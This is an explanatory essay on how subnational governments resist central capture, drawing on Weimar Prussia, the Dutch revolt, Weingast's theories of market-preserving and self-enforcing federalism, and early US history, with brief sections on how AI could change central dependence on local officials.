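# Subnational Governments as Bases of Resistance to Central Capture in the AI Era

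## Subnational governments, central capture and the power to refuse

A subnational government is the government of a state, province, region or city, with its own officials and some powers of its own. Writers on constitutions have long valued such governments as a guard against central capture, in which one person, party or group gains lasting control of the national government, free of effective checks. When subnational governments do prevent capture, they do so by refusing to carry out, fund or permit what the national government (the center) wants, and by making the refusal hold.

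Some subnational governments' refusals have held for decades, while others have collapsed within a day. The spread of AI makes this difference more interesting, because a central government that can buy or build machines to do the work of clerks, police and analysts may depend less on people who answer to someone else. Two cases from long before AI show what that dependence involves.

### Prussia, 1932 to 1934

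The Weimar Republic, the German state of 1918 to 1933, was a federation, and about three fifths of its people lived in one member state, Prussia. *The Death of the Prussian Republic* (Beck, 1959) describes how Prussia's government, led by Social Democrats, used its powers against the Nazis by barring civil servants from joining the party and keeping Hitler from speaking in public in the state between 1925 and 1928. In April 1932 the governing coalition lost its majority in the state parliament. No other bloc had the absolute majority required to elect a new minister president, so Otto Braun's cabinet stayed on as a caretaker.

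Franz von Papen became German chancellor at the start of June with almost no party support, and governed by the president's emergency powers. Beck thinks that a promise to change the Prussian government helped win him the Nazis' toleration. His cabinet first put financial pressure on Prussia by cancelling an earlier undertaking to pay it 100 million marks for its shares in a rural settlement bank. This left a hole of that size in the state budget and gave the cabinet a possible ground for intervention. The Prussian ministers closed the hole within days by taxing the slaughter of cattle and cutting civil servants' pay by 2.5 to 5 percent, which was enough to avert intervention for the time being.

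On 20 July Papen summoned three of the ministers, who expected to discuss finance and agriculture, and told them that President Hindenburg had made him commissioner for Prussia. The decree, translated in Tschentscher's *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order*, let the chancellor dismiss the Prussian ministers, do the minister president's job himself and appoint others to run the ministries. It relied on Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president compel a state that neglected its duties and, separately, take emergency measures when public order was in danger. Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, answered that he would "yield only to force". A second decree put Berlin and the surrounding province under army command. Soldiers arrested the Berlin police chief and two of his subordinates and held them for an hour and a half. That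 evening Severing gave up his office to a newly appointed police chief and two officers.

The news agency JTA, in *Martial Law Declared in Prussia* (1932), put the Prussian police at 90,000 men. The whole German army had 100,000. Beck argues that the Prussian ministers did not fight because they expected to lose. The police would probably have stayed loyal, but they faced a bloody defeat against the army, and calling out the republican militia might have brought in the Nazi paramilitaries on the other side. A general strike looked hopeless in a depression. A national election was less than two weeks away, and the ministers trusted the courts. They also believed that they could not defend the rule of law by breaking it. Beck finds these reasons sound given what the ministers knew, but he allows that resistance had an outside chance of success. The national government might have blundered,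 and five months later its army minister backed away from civil war against weaker opponents.

The constitutional court gave Prussia's ministers a partial victory, but it came too late. The court refused to suspend the decree while the case ran and did not rule until 25 October. The judges rejected the charge that Prussia had failed in its duties, but held that the president could temporarily strip the ministers of most of their powers to restore order. Prussia's lawyers had argued that Papen stirred up the disorder himself by lifting a ban on Nazi uniforms. Political violence killed 99 people between the lifting of the ban and the coup. Braun's cabinet kept the right to represent Prussia in its own parliament, in dealings with other states and in the Reichsrat, the national chamber of the states, but it did not regain control of the police. Within days, the commissioners disregarded the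 ruling and reorganized the Prussian ministries by decree.

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. In March his interior minister installed commissioners in Bavaria, Saxony, Hamburg and four other states, in several cases by something close to a coup. In April a new law placed governors over the states, with power to appoint and dismiss their cabinets. Beck traces that office directly back to 20 July 1932. The southern states had resisted Papen over the uniforms more stubbornly than Prussia had, and Baden and Bavaria had joined Prussia's lawsuit, but this did not protect them once the central government controlled Prussia, the largest state.

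The German states formally lost their autonomy on 30 January 1934, when a statute abolished their parliaments, transferred their powers to the center and put their governments under national command (*Law About the Reconstruction of the Empire*, translated by Tschentscher). The Reichsrat, to which the state governments sent members, consented unanimously; by then the Nazis controlled all of those governments. Two weeks later the national cabinet abolished the Reichsrat too (*Law About the Abolishment of the Senate*, also translated by Tschentscher), although the March 1933 act that let the cabinet legislate alone had promised to preserve it.

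### The Dutch provinces from 1572

In the sixteenth century, the Low Countries were a collection of provinces under one ruler, Philip II of Spain. Each province had its own privileges and its own assembly, called the States. Philip's governor, the Duke of Alba, arrived with Spanish troops in 1567. He executed opponents, overrode town privileges and demanded a new sales tax, the tenth penny. In April 1572 rebel privateers seized the port of Brielle, and towns in Holland and Zeeland began to change sides, some against the wishes of their local rulers. In Enkhuizen, according to *Serving the King and Resisting Him*, a study of the loyalties of the time, armed citizens confronted one another and the magistrates called out the militia for protection against sailors and fishermen. The town still went over to the rebel leader, William of Orange.

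That July the nobility and twelve towns of Holland met at Dordrecht. Leiden University's *First 'free' Assembly of States of Holland, 19-20 July 1572* gives the proceedings in English, and they deal largely with finance. Orange had an army waiting and no money for it. His envoy asked for 100,000 crowns in cash and for bonds worth another 500,000 guilders. The deputies agreed to take the excises and subsidies already held by the tax collectors, keep levying the excises, and force objectors to pay. They called in gold and silver from churches and guilds, recording it in inventories and issuing receipts. They pledged their towns' credit for the bonds, and each town could deduct what it paid from its later taxes.

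The Duke of Alba had the larger army but could not pay it. In September 1573 the States of Holland wrote to the provinces that still obeyed him, in a letter printed in *Texts concerning the Revolt of the Netherlands* (Kossmann and Mellink, 1974). They claimed that he owed his Spanish soldiers more than 28 months' wages and was about to ask the loyal provinces for two million guilders a year. They advised those provinces to stop paying, and asked what he could do "if you would only withdraw your help from him". Holland was at war and wanted allies, so its figures deserve some suspicion, but later events supported its general point. Philip II defaulted on his debts in 1575, and in 1576 his unpaid troops mutinied and sacked Antwerp.

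Tracy (2008), in *The Founding of the Dutch Republic*, argues that the towns of Holland set the strategy of the war because they paid for it. Holland supplied over 60 percent of the taxes and an even larger share of the war loans. Its towns spent the money first on securing their own borders, and behind those secure borders trade boomed and the taxes kept coming in. Fritschy, in *A 'financial revolution' reconsidered*, gives taxation more weight than borrowing for several decades, which makes control of local excises look even more important.

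Wealth alone does not explain the result. Flanders and Brabant were larger than Holland and traditionally richer, and they also rebelled, but Philip's army retook them. *The field of finance*, a study of war and taxation in the three provinces, attributes this mainly to the fighting, which ran through Flanders and Brabant from 1578 and made new taxes impossible to collect there. It adds that fewer people in those provinces took part in government than in Holland, so fewer had a stake in it.

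### What a unit needs in order to refuse

Seven resources recur in these stories. They do not count equally, and Prussia had most of them on paper.

Legal authority matters chiefly because it settles whom officials should obey. Prussia had a strong legal case, and much of it persuaded the judges. But Article 48 let the central government put its own man in charge of the Prussian administration, and officials' habit of obeying their superiors then helped Papen. Holland's legal case was weaker. The king had appointed Orange as stadholder, or provincial governor, and the Dordrecht deputies reasoned that Orange still held the post because nobody had lawfully dismissed him. That argument was enough to give the towns a lawful superior other than Alba.

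The money that matters most is own-source revenue, the taxes and fees that a subnational government controls itself. The Prussian cattle tax and the Dutch excises both provided such revenue, but Prussia shows that a balanced budget protects against only one kind of attack.

A subnational government can rely on its officials and police only as far as it controls their appointment. Within two days of the coup, the commissioners had removed the police chiefs of eight Prussian cities, including Cologne and Kiel, and the heads of four provinces. Within a week they had told Prussian civil servants that they could now join the Nazi party. In Holland, no single office would have given Alba control of the towns. He would have had to replace the council in each one, and each town had its own walls.

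The deputies at Dordrecht repeatedly discussed records. They arranged to open the charters in Gouda castle, list them and copy the most important, and they asked Orange's commander to protect the accounts and registers in The Hague. A government cannot tax for long without its tax records. In Prussia, an official in Severing's ministry leaked an embellished account of a colleague's meeting with two Communist deputies to the national interior minister, and Papen's lawyers later used the meeting in court.

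Several units can act together only if they can communicate. Each Dutch town was to name one or two people to keep Orange and the other towns informed, and the deputies agreed to write to towns in Brabant and elsewhere. On 20 July 1932 Otto Braun learned by telephone that soldiers had occupied his ministry and that he could no longer use his official car, and he took no official action for two days.

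In 1572, technical means were ships, guns, fortifications and people who knew how to use them. The deputies at Dordrecht wanted Orange to appoint an admiral who would ask the coastal towns for information and advice before hiring captains. Today technical means also include computing. An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on numerical parameters tuned on large amounts of data. Compute is the specialized chips and data centers used to train and run such models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

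The last resource is an elected mandate. Braun's cabinet had lost its majority three months before the coup, and the national government's lawyers used this to argue that a caretaker could not speak for Prussia. The Dutch town councils had no popular mandate; Grayson, in *The Civic Militia in the County of Holland, 1560-81*, counts them among the patrician elite. A mandate is evidently not essential. It probably matters most where people expect one, because its absence then gives hesitant officials a reason to stand aside.

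### Federation, veto, secession and opposition

Constitutions protect these resources to very different degrees. A federal constitution divides power between the center and the units so that neither can abolish the other's sphere alone. Under revocable autonomy, the center grants self-government and can legally take it back. Weimar Germany was a federation, but an emergency clause allowed the center to suspend a state's government. The court called such a suspension strictly temporary, yet fifteen months later the states had no powers left. Whether a federal bargain lasts depends heavily on whether officials at each level gain by keeping it.

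Refusal is easy to confuse with a formal veto, which is a legal right to block a decision, usually through a chamber or a consent requirement. The West German constitution of 1949 contains one as a direct response to the Reich's takeover of Prussia in 1932. As Beck notes, the center needs the approval of the states' chamber to use compulsion against a state, and must give back control of a state's police if the chamber demands it. A veto works as long as the center respects the law, but refusal can continue after the center stops doing so. Refusal can also occur where a subnational government has no veto, as in Holland.

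A subnational unit that refuses central orders may never want to secede, and a threat to secede can cost it allies among the other units. In his 1572 instruction to his envoy, also in Kossmann and Mellink, Orange professed no aim except to restore the old rights of the States under King Philip's lawful rule. Most of the rebel provinces renounced Philip only in 1581, so for nine years they refused to obey him while claiming to act in his name.

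A subnational government can also give an opposition a base for holding office, gaining experience and showing voters what it can do. Prussia did this for the Social Democrats, who had been out of the national government since 1930. Such a base is a check on central capture, but it works through the next national election, and an opposition can use it while carrying out every order from the center. Two cases cannot show how often either mechanism has stopped an elected autocrat.

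### The argument about AI

The reason to think that AI will weaken this kind of resistance comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Refusal works when the center needs something the unit holds, or cannot cheaply override the unit.
2. AI can supply that thing, or make overriding cheap.
3. The center, or a few companies, hold that AI.
4. So refusal weakens.

Holland fits the claim about need very well, since Alba needed taxes that he could not collect without the towns. Papen needed the Prussian police and administration, but he got them by replacing the people at the top. To fit Prussia, the claim must add that the unit holds what the center needs in a form the center cannot take over by replacing a few officeholders. A case would count against the claim if a unit held something the center badly needed, in a form that was hard to seize, and lost anyway. So would a case where the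 center could easily have overridden a unit but gave way because it accepted a court ruling or feared the voters.

The claim that AI can substitute for what a subnational government holds concerns particular tasks. AI could plausibly take over reading tax returns, searching records and drafting orders. It is harder to see how it would replace a signature that the law requires from a local official, or knowledge that local people have never written down. The claim fails to the extent that AI systems depend on data that local officials gather and can withhold. It also fails if central governments that adopt AI still need as many cooperative local staff as before.

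Who holds the AI is an empirical question, and the answer can change quickly. The third premise would be weaker if regional governments owned data centers or could run capable open-weight models on their own machines. It would also be weaker if companies sold to both regional and central governments and refused to cut off a region when the central government asked. Companies are separate from the central government, and one that turned down such a request would be practicing a kind of refusal itself.

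Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs two further assumptions. The first premise is that refusal works when the center is dependent. It follows that refusal weakens as the dependence shrinks only if dependence is the main thing that makes refusal work and the unit gains nothing comparable from AI. A province that used AI to run its tax office with fewer people, or to detect a quiet transfer of its records, might gain more than it lost. Prussia also fits the argument poorly. Its government fell to a decree, a few soldiers and three policemen, so a center that can already appoint new heads to a unit's police and ministries has little need of AI to override it. The premises are strongest where a center faces many separate councils that each collect their own taxes and keep their own books, as in the Dutch towns.

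## Market-preserving federalism

The towns of Holland could refuse the Duke of Alba because they controlled taxes he needed. Stanford political scientist Barry Weingast has developed a general theory of how such local power limits a central government and why officials might respect the limits.

In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) starts from a dilemma. Markets need a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts, but a government that strong can also confiscate what people earn. People who expect confiscation invest less, which harms the economy even before the government takes anything. A ruler's promise not to confiscate helps little if the ruler can break it without consequence. The limits on government therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that officials at every level find it in their own interest to keep them. Weingast argues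 that one kind of federation, which he calls market-preserving federalism, can supply such limits.

Qian and Weingast (1997) add in *Federalism as a Commitment to Preserving Market Incentives* that governments also do damage by rescuing failing firms, because managers who expect a rescue have little reason to be careful. They argue that a federation guards against both seizure and rescue by spreading authority and information among many competing governments.

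### The five conditions

The first feature of a market-preserving federation is a hierarchy of governments, each with a defined sphere of authority. If one government decides everything, people and firms cannot escape its decisions by moving elsewhere in the country.

The autonomy of the lower governments must also be institutionalized, so that the center cannot take it back at will. Weingast (2007), in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, gives Mexico as an example where this condition was not met. Mexican presidents could remove state governors, and Carlos Salinas removed more than half of them between 1988 and 1994. Few governors in that position will defy the president, whatever powers the constitution gives their states.

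Local authority over the economy means that subnational governments do most of the regulating and provide most local services. Without it, they cannot try different policies or compete through them. In India, the central government made most of the important economic decisions between 1950 and 1990, and Weingast partly blames this for the country's slow growth during that period.

In a common market, goods, capital and workers cross internal borders freely, and the central government usually has to keep those borders open. *Federalism, Chinese Style* (Weingast, Qian and Montinola, early 1994) describes what happened in the Chinese province of Jiangxi when it did not. In 1985 farmers there began selling their hogs to richer neighboring provinces, where prices were higher. The provincial government wanted cheap pork for its own cities, so it set up tax offices on the border. Counties and townships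 then set up more, because whoever collected the tax could keep it, and hog production fell dramatically.

The last condition is a hard budget constraint, which means a government cannot print money, borrow without limit or count on a bailout. When the constraint is soft, officials can overspend and leave others to pay. State governments did this in Argentina in the 1980s and Brazil in the 1990s until the federal governments bailed them out, and both countries suffered hyperinflation.

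*Market Preserving Federalism in the USA* (2024), an essay on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, explains why local authority, open borders and hard budgets work only together. States with authority can adopt different policies, and people and firms can leave states whose policies they dislike. Officials care when they leave because their own budget shrinks.

How much subnational governments care about local growth depends on how much of any extra revenue they keep. Suppose a country pools all its taxes and divides them equally among n provinces. One province pays for a road, and the new business along it adds 1 peso to the pool. That province gets back only 1/n of the peso, or about 4 centavos with Argentina's 23 provinces. Weingast has gathered estimates of how much governments actually kept of each additional unit of revenue: about 10 percent for Russian cities, 23 percent for Mexican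 states in 1995, 89 percent for Chinese provinces between 1981 and 1992, and close to 100 percent for American states in the nineteenth century. He warns that this figure alone is unlikely to explain long-term growth.

### England, the United States and China

Weingast points out that for three centuries the richest nation has almost always been a federation, beginning with the Dutch Republic. To include eighteenth-century England, he has to count it as a federation in practice. Unpaid local gentry, serving as justices of the peace, administered much of the economic regulation there, and the crown had little control over them after the revolution of 1688. Parliament could still have overruled them by statute, so their autonomy probably owed more to the gentry's seats in Parliament than to any legal division of powers.

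The early United States fits the theory better. The states did most of the regulating and kept the revenue they raised, while the Supreme Court repeatedly struck down their trade barriers. When eight states defaulted on their debts in the early 1840s, Congress declined to take the debts over. But Wibbels (2003), in *Bailouts, budget constraints, and leviathans*, objects that research praising hard budgets does not explain how they arise or become self-enforcing. That research also neglects a danger identified by Weingast's own school, that a center strong enough to discipline the regions is probably too strong for anyone to check. According to the blog Economist Writing Every Day, the common market and hard budgets mostly survive in today's United States, and whether the states can still push back against Washington is a much greater concern. In 1913, state legislatures lost the power to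 choose US senators.

China after 1978 is the least obvious of the cases, because it had no federal constitution, independent courts or competitive elections. From 1980 to the end of 1993, each province negotiated a fiscal contract with Beijing, agreeing to hand over a set amount or share of its revenue for several years and keep the rest. By Weingast and colleagues' count, 19 of the 35 provinces and cities with such agreements from 1988 to 1993 kept every additional yuan they collected, and another ten kept everything above a threshold.

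Local governments responded by going into business. By the end of 1992, enterprises owned by townships and villages produced between a quarter and a third of China's industrial output. They faced hard budget constraints. About three million of them went bankrupt or changed hands in 1989, while the state rescued nearly all of its own loss-making firms that year. Provinces also learned from one another. Binzhou, a prefecture in Hunan, first put tax offices on the border to try to stop goods from flowing to higher-priced markets in neighboring Guangdong. In 1988, after years of watching the prefecture across the border prosper, it withdrew the offices and earned far more from taxing the new trade than they had ever brought in.

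The main evidence that this autonomy could withstand pressure from Beijing comes from the years after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. Premier Li Peng tried to return control of investment and finance from the provinces to the center, as party elders had done in 1962 and 1981. The governor of Guangdong refused, many other governors followed him, and the attempt failed. Weingast and colleagues suggest several reasons. The center would have had to support the people recentralization put out of work. Rich provinces had deliberately left wealth in households and firms, where Beijing could not easily reach it. Officials in those provinces had also stopped wanting promotion, which weakened one of the center's main ways of controlling them. Beijing still commanded the army and appointed senior officials.

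Other scholars doubt that decentralization deserves so much credit. In *Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?* (2006), Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman find that none of the main arguments establishes a convincing link with China's growth. Blanchard and Shleifer (2000), in *Federalism with and without Political Centralization*, accept that decentralization helped in China but argue that it did so little for Russia because Moscow in the 1990s, unlike Beijing, could not reward and punish its governors. Zhang (2006), in *Fiscal Decentralization and Political Centralization in China*, likewise describes decentralized finances under a centralized government that issues strong orders from the top. If they are right, provincial competition worked partly because the provinces were politically weak, which fits poorly with a theory in which strong provinces restrain the center.

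### Whether competition restrains local rulers

The theory relies on people and firms being able to leave. Capital moves easily, but most people have jobs, families and homes that tie them to a place. In China the household registration system also tied schooling and welfare to a person's place of origin. An estimated 60 to 100 million Chinese had left home to look for work by the early 1990s, but local governments could turn them away. In early 1993 Shanghai deported migrants who could not find jobs.

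Chinese localities competed fiercely for investors. Weingast and colleagues report that the number of development zones rose from 117 in 1991 to about 2,700 in 1992, and the terms offered to foreign firms became extremely favorable. Only about 2 percent of the new zones came into use, and most of the idle ones stood on arable land. This competition restrained local rulers in their dealings with investors, but it protected farmers much less because they could not move their land to another province.

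Even the effect on investors may depend on a region's starting conditions. Cai and Treisman (2005), in *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?*, challenge the view that competition for capital disciplines governments, which is shared by scholars who welcome that discipline and scholars who object to it. The discipline is plausible where regions start out roughly alike. But a poor inland province that expects to fail to attract investment whatever it does has little reason to build roads or curb its officials, who may gain more by extracting money from residents who cannot leave.

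Regions can also attract firms by helping them break national rules. Cai and Treisman's *State corroding federalism* (2004) models regions that compete by shielding firms from the center's tax collectors, regulators and bankruptcy courts, with examples from Russia, China and the United States. In the model, this competition weakens national law enforcement and usually leaves people worse off. The implications for central capture are more mixed, since officials who hide firms from an honest tax service could also hide them from an autocrat's.

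The political scientist Jonathan Rodden and the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman raised a related objection in *Does Federalism Preserve Markets?* (1997). They questioned whether local politicians would put the wishes of mobile investors first, since politicians also need the support of people and businesses that don't move, and these may want protection from outside competitors. Whether a governor defends open markets then depends on local politics, which the five conditions leave out.

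Weingast's 2007 survey partly answers these critics. He assumes only that all officials prefer more revenue, because it helps them pursue their other goals, so much of his explanation rests on the tax system. He cites the economist Pranab Bardhan's doubt that the standard theory suits developing countries, where workers often cannot move freely. Weingast treats restricted movement as a violation of the common-market condition and expects it to lead to more corruption. He thus uses the five conditions to predict how different federations go wrong. This version of the theory is more modest and easier to defend, but it is also harder to refute, because one can nearly always find a condition that a failed federation did not meet.

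He also concedes that "we know too little about the mechanisms" that keep some federal systems going. One possible mechanism is the party system. Where national leaders dominate the parties, as they did in Mexico, local politicians tend to accept the loss of local powers. Where local leaders dominate, as in Brazil in the late 1990s, they can extract bailouts from the central government. He thinks a balance between the two serves decentralization best. Another possible mechanism is joint resistance by the states when the central government oversteps its authority, which he and others have modeled formally.

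### The 1994 tax reform

Government revenue in China fell from 31 percent of national income in 1978 to 15 percent by 1992, and Beijing wanted a larger share of that revenue. On 1 January 1994 it replaced the fiscal contracts with a single national rule for dividing taxes. It took three quarters of the value-added tax, the largest source of revenue, and set up its own tax offices in the provinces, where it had relied on local collectors. Within a year the center's share of government revenue rose from under a quarter to more than half.

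In return, Beijing promised each province at least its 1993 revenue, so local collections surged in the last months of that year. Weingast and colleagues, writing as the reform began, thought a formal division of taxes could satisfy both sides. They also proposed a national body of governors or other provincial representatives with a real say in central decisions, perhaps in exchange for the extra revenue. Beijing got the revenue but did not create the body.

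China's decentralization of revenue, then, did depend on the center's consent. The provinces could bargain over the terms of the change but could not prevent it. Their earlier success against Li Peng may have owed a good deal to divisions in Beijing, where leaders were deadlocked over market reform until Deng Xiaoping toured the south in early 1992. By 1994 the leaders agreed on a market economy and on the central government's need for revenue.

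The reform left provinces with most of their authority over the local economy, and China went on growing fast for many years. That growth is a problem for the theory, which holds that investors will trust local autonomy only if it is secure. In 2007 Weingast still classed China as market-preserving but acknowledged that the institutional security of its system was "in some doubt". Either secure autonomy matters less for growth than he supposed, or investors trusted something else, such as the party's own need for growth.

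### Markets and political freedom

Federalism is often said to protect both markets and political freedom. Weingast's conditions for market-preserving federalism concern only relations between governments. Weingast and colleagues say that their definition does not depend on individual rights, elections or a written constitution, and that China had made little progress toward democracy. For about fifteen years, China's provinces gained protection for their firms and budgets while the Communist Party kept its monopoly of power. Li Peng's government sent the army against protesters in 1989 but soon afterward could not make Guangdong give up its control over investment.

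In the United States, Southern states used their autonomy to keep the national government from interfering with slavery, which the law treated as a property right. These states strongly protected local property owners while denying millions of people all freedom.

Local revenue can help keep elections meaningful where they exist. Weingast describes a tactic, which he and his co-authors call "tragic brilliance," in which a ruling party pays for water, roads or schools only in places that vote for it. Voters who prefer the opposition then support the ruling party anyway because they need the services. A local government with enough revenue of its own can pay for these services itself, which leaves its voters freer to choose. But local revenue gives a province no particular reason to demand elections where there are none, and a center that leaves provincial budgets alone may meet little resistance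 to capture.

### AI and the five conditions

AI bears most directly on institutionalized autonomy and on local authority over the economy. In 1994 Weingast and colleagues argued that China's provinces were secure partly because Beijing no longer had the administrative apparatus to monitor and plan the economy as it once had. AI that reads tax, bank and company records could rebuild part of that apparatus and find wealth that provinces had kept out of Beijing's reach. Local authority can also pass to companies. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Federalism Chinese Style*, Lizhi Liu and Weingast argue that Beijing has in effect left dispute resolution and fraud prevention to private online marketplaces. The more of this work national platforms do with AI, the less remains for provincial officials. AI may also strain hard budgets if it shifts regional tax bases, and differing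 state AI laws raise the old question of how much local variation is compatible with a common market.

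## Self-enforcing federalism and why federations centralize

Weingast's five conditions describe a healthy federation, but they last only if the national government has a reason to leave the provinces alone and the provinces have a reason to keep funding it. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, model these problems formally and call them the two dilemmas of federalism. A national government that is too strong overwhelms the provinces and takes their money and powers, while one that is too weak lets each province enjoy a common defense or currency and leave the others to pay for it. Measures that ease one dilemma tend to worsen the other, because an army strong enough to defend every province can also be used against any of them.

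The United States met the free-riding problem first. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, Congress could vote for an army but had to ask the states for the money, and many refused. Nationalists tried three times in the 1780s to give Congress its own tax, but each attempt failed because a single state could veto it. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast find that the Articles made it almost impossible for Congress to enforce any of its measures. The drafters of the 1787 Constitution then had to give the center enough power to collect revenue but not enough to take over.

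### The federal bargain as a repeated game

In the model, a center and a number of states play a repeated game. The states first vote on how much power, z, to grant the center. In each round, every state contributes one unit of money, shirks by paying nothing, or leaves the federation for good. Each shirker has a probability q of being exposed to everyone. The center decides how much of each state's unit to return in public goods, x, and which states must pay a fine, f. The goods are worth θ > 1 times the money spent on them, because some things are cheaper to provide for a whole country at once.

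A more powerful center makes better use of the money, so θ rises with z, but at a decreasing rate. The exit cost c, what a state loses by leaving, also rises with z, but at an increasing rate. This loss comes mainly from the force that the state expects the center to use against it.

A state's payoff in one round is

(1 − s)[θ(z)x − f(z)m] − k − s·c(z)

where k is 1 if the state contributes, m is 1 if the center fines it, s is 1 if it leaves, and each is otherwise 0. A state that stays and pays therefore gets θx − 1, while a state that leaves loses c once and gets nothing afterwards. (The 1997 draft keeps the fine fixed. Writing it as f(z) allows for a strong center that can also punish harder.) All players value a payment in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payment today.

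States contribute only if q·f is greater than 1, where q is the chance that the center catches a shirking state, f is the fine, and each state owes one unit. A state that shirks keeps its unit and still receives the public goods, so the expected fine must be larger than one unit. If the center catches one shirker in four, the fine must exceed four units. The center keeps the fines, so it would gain by fining every state. The states deter this by threatening to all stop contributing if the center fines a state that has not been caught shirking.

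The center must also return a share of each unit that falls between two limits. If it returns less than [1 − (1 − δ)c]/θ, the states will leave. If it returns more than 1 − (1 − δ)(1 + δc), it keeps too little each round to prefer a long future of modest income to taking everything at once.

### What a high exit cost does

Suppose that public goods are worth one and a half times what they cost (θ = 1.5) and that the discount factor δ is 0.9, which makes a steady income worth ten times its amount per round.

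If leaving is free, a state stays as long as the goods it gets back are worth at least the unit it pays, which requires x to be at least 0.67. A center that cheats gets 1 unit from each state today and nothing afterwards. For honesty to be at least as profitable, the center must keep at least 0.10 from each state per round, so x can be at most 0.90.

Now suppose leaving costs 5. A state that loses 0.5 in every round loses 5 in total, the same as if it left. The center can therefore return goods worth as little as 0.5 without driving the state out, which means an x of 0.33. Cheating also becomes more attractive to the center. A center that cheats takes 1 unit now and collects the departing state's exit cost of 5 in the next round, which is worth 4.5 today. Honesty must be worth at least 5.5 to the center to match this, so the center must keep at least 0.55 per round and can return at most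 0.45.

| Exit cost | Share of each unit the center must return | Value to the state of what it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 to 0.90 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.53 to 0.72 | 0.80 to 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.33 to 0.45 | 0.50 to 0.68 |

At an exit cost of 5, even the most generous stable arrangement leaves a state worse off than if it had never joined, yet the state stays. With these numbers, states would decline to join any federation whose exit cost they expected to exceed about 2.6. The exit cost can reach 5 only if the center grows after the founding or if the federation was imposed from above. The country as a whole also loses, because each unit the center keeps does not produce the extra half.

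The result depends heavily on two simplifying assumptions, that the state leaves in the round after a betrayal and that the center then collects the whole exit cost, as it might if the departing state paid to avert a threatened war. De Figueiredo and Weingast point out that if the center gained nothing from the departure, as in a stalemated civil war, the upper limit would go back to 0.90. With an exit cost of 5, the center could then return anything from 0.33 to 0.90. In that version, high exit costs make exploitation possible but not inevitable.

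In the model, a state also cannot refuse one order while obeying the rest. A state that withholds money because the center would use it unlawfully counts as shirking, and its only other way to protest is to leave. Most of the refusals that matter for central capture fall somewhere between shirking and leaving.

When the states design the federation themselves, majority voting gives the center the amount of power preferred by the state with the median exit cost. If the center designs it, the center gives itself more power, up to the point where the state with the highest exit cost is barely willing to take part. The center gains at the expense of the country as a whole. De Figueiredo and Weingast also expect the center to treat states unequally, returning less to those that would find it harder to leave. They suggest that Montana and Rhode Island would therefore subsidize Washington more heavily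 than California does. However, the model has no equivalent of the US Senate, where each of these states has two votes.

### Agreeing on when to resist

Any division between the two limits can last, including one that gives the center nearly everything. The states do best if they all punish the center at the same point, which requires agreeing beforehand on what counts as going too far. De Figueiredo and Weingast see this agreement as the main function of a written constitution. When its drafters can choose the point in advance, they choose the strictest one the center will tolerate.

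Weingast had modeled the underlying problem as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). The ruler can survive a challenge from one group but not from both, so he takes from one and either leaves the other alone or shares the spoils with it. The injured group would suffer badly if its challenge failed, and the favored group has little reason to join in. A limit on the ruler holds only if both groups expect each other to react to a violation against either. This mutual expectation is hard to establish because the groups usually differ in what they most want protected. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the argument to legal order in general, where many separate people who must enforce the rules need a shared standard of what deserves punishment.

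States can face the same problem as the groups, as in 1932, when the other German states had to decide whether Papen's attack on Prussia was also an attack on them. The same reasoning applies within a single administration. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that publicly known law can change what officials do when a superior orders them to violate rights, because it lets each official anticipate how the others will respond. An official who expects to be the only one refusing will probably comply.

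James Madison described how the states could resist federal encroachment in *The Federalist* no. 46, one of the newspaper essays he wrote in 1788 to win support for the Constitution. He expected that an encroachment on one state would alarm all of them, and that they would write to one another, plan a common resistance and refuse to cooperate with federal officers. If the dispute led to fighting, he estimated, a federal army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men would face a militia of nearly half a million under officers chosen by the states. His argument assumed that the states would agree quickly and that the federal government would have few soldiers and clerks.

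The theory got its first test ten years later, in 1798, when a Congress controlled by President John Adams's Federalist party passed the Alien and Sedition Acts. These let the president deport foreigners he judged dangerous and made it a crime to publish false and malicious writing against the government. Prosecutors used the Sedition Act to jail opposition newspaper editors. Adams's vice president and rival, Thomas Jefferson, secretly drafted resolutions for the Kentucky legislature, and Madison did the same for Virginia's. Both legislatures declared the acts unconstitutional, and Kentucky's also declared them void. They invited the other states to join them.

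The resolutions failed to coordinate the states. No other legislature endorsed them, and several in the North formally rejected them, some replying that the courts should judge federal laws. But the resolutions gave the opposition a clear statement of the limits on federal power, which it took to the voters. In 1800 Jefferson beat Adams by 73 electoral votes to 65, and his party won both houses of Congress. The Sedition Act expired in March 1801, and Jefferson pardoned the people convicted under it. De Figueiredo and Weingast conclude that the backlash kept national politicians within the accepted limits for about a generation, since crossing them could end a career. New taxes and a split in his own party also hurt Adams, so the resolutions were only part of the reason he lost. The two states mainly contributed legislatures that the president's party did not control and could not prosecute.

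A generation later, South Carolina went further. Congress had passed high tariffs, which hurt a state that depended on cotton exports, and in 1832 South Carolina declared them void within its borders. In the model, this doctrine of nullification would have let every state defy the federal government with almost no penalty. Each could have obeyed only the federal laws it liked, which would have brought back the free-riding of the 1780s. President Andrew Jackson defeated nullification but met much of the demand behind it by committing his Democratic party to a small federal government that would leave slavery alone. That commitment kept the party competitive in both North and South. Democrats held the presidency and both houses in 8 of the 16 Congresses between 1829 and 1861, so they had little reason to abandon it.

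The most carefully coordinated limit on the federal government in these years protected slavery. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* page describes how a rule keeping the numbers of free and slave states equal gave the South a veto. The rule survived crises in 1820 and 1850 but broke down in 1860 and 1861. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast 2013) argues that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except over slavery.

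### Why centers tend to grow

Nothing in the model makes the central government grow once the states have set its powers. In practice, most federal governments have gained power over their member states since their founding, and scholars have offered several explanations.

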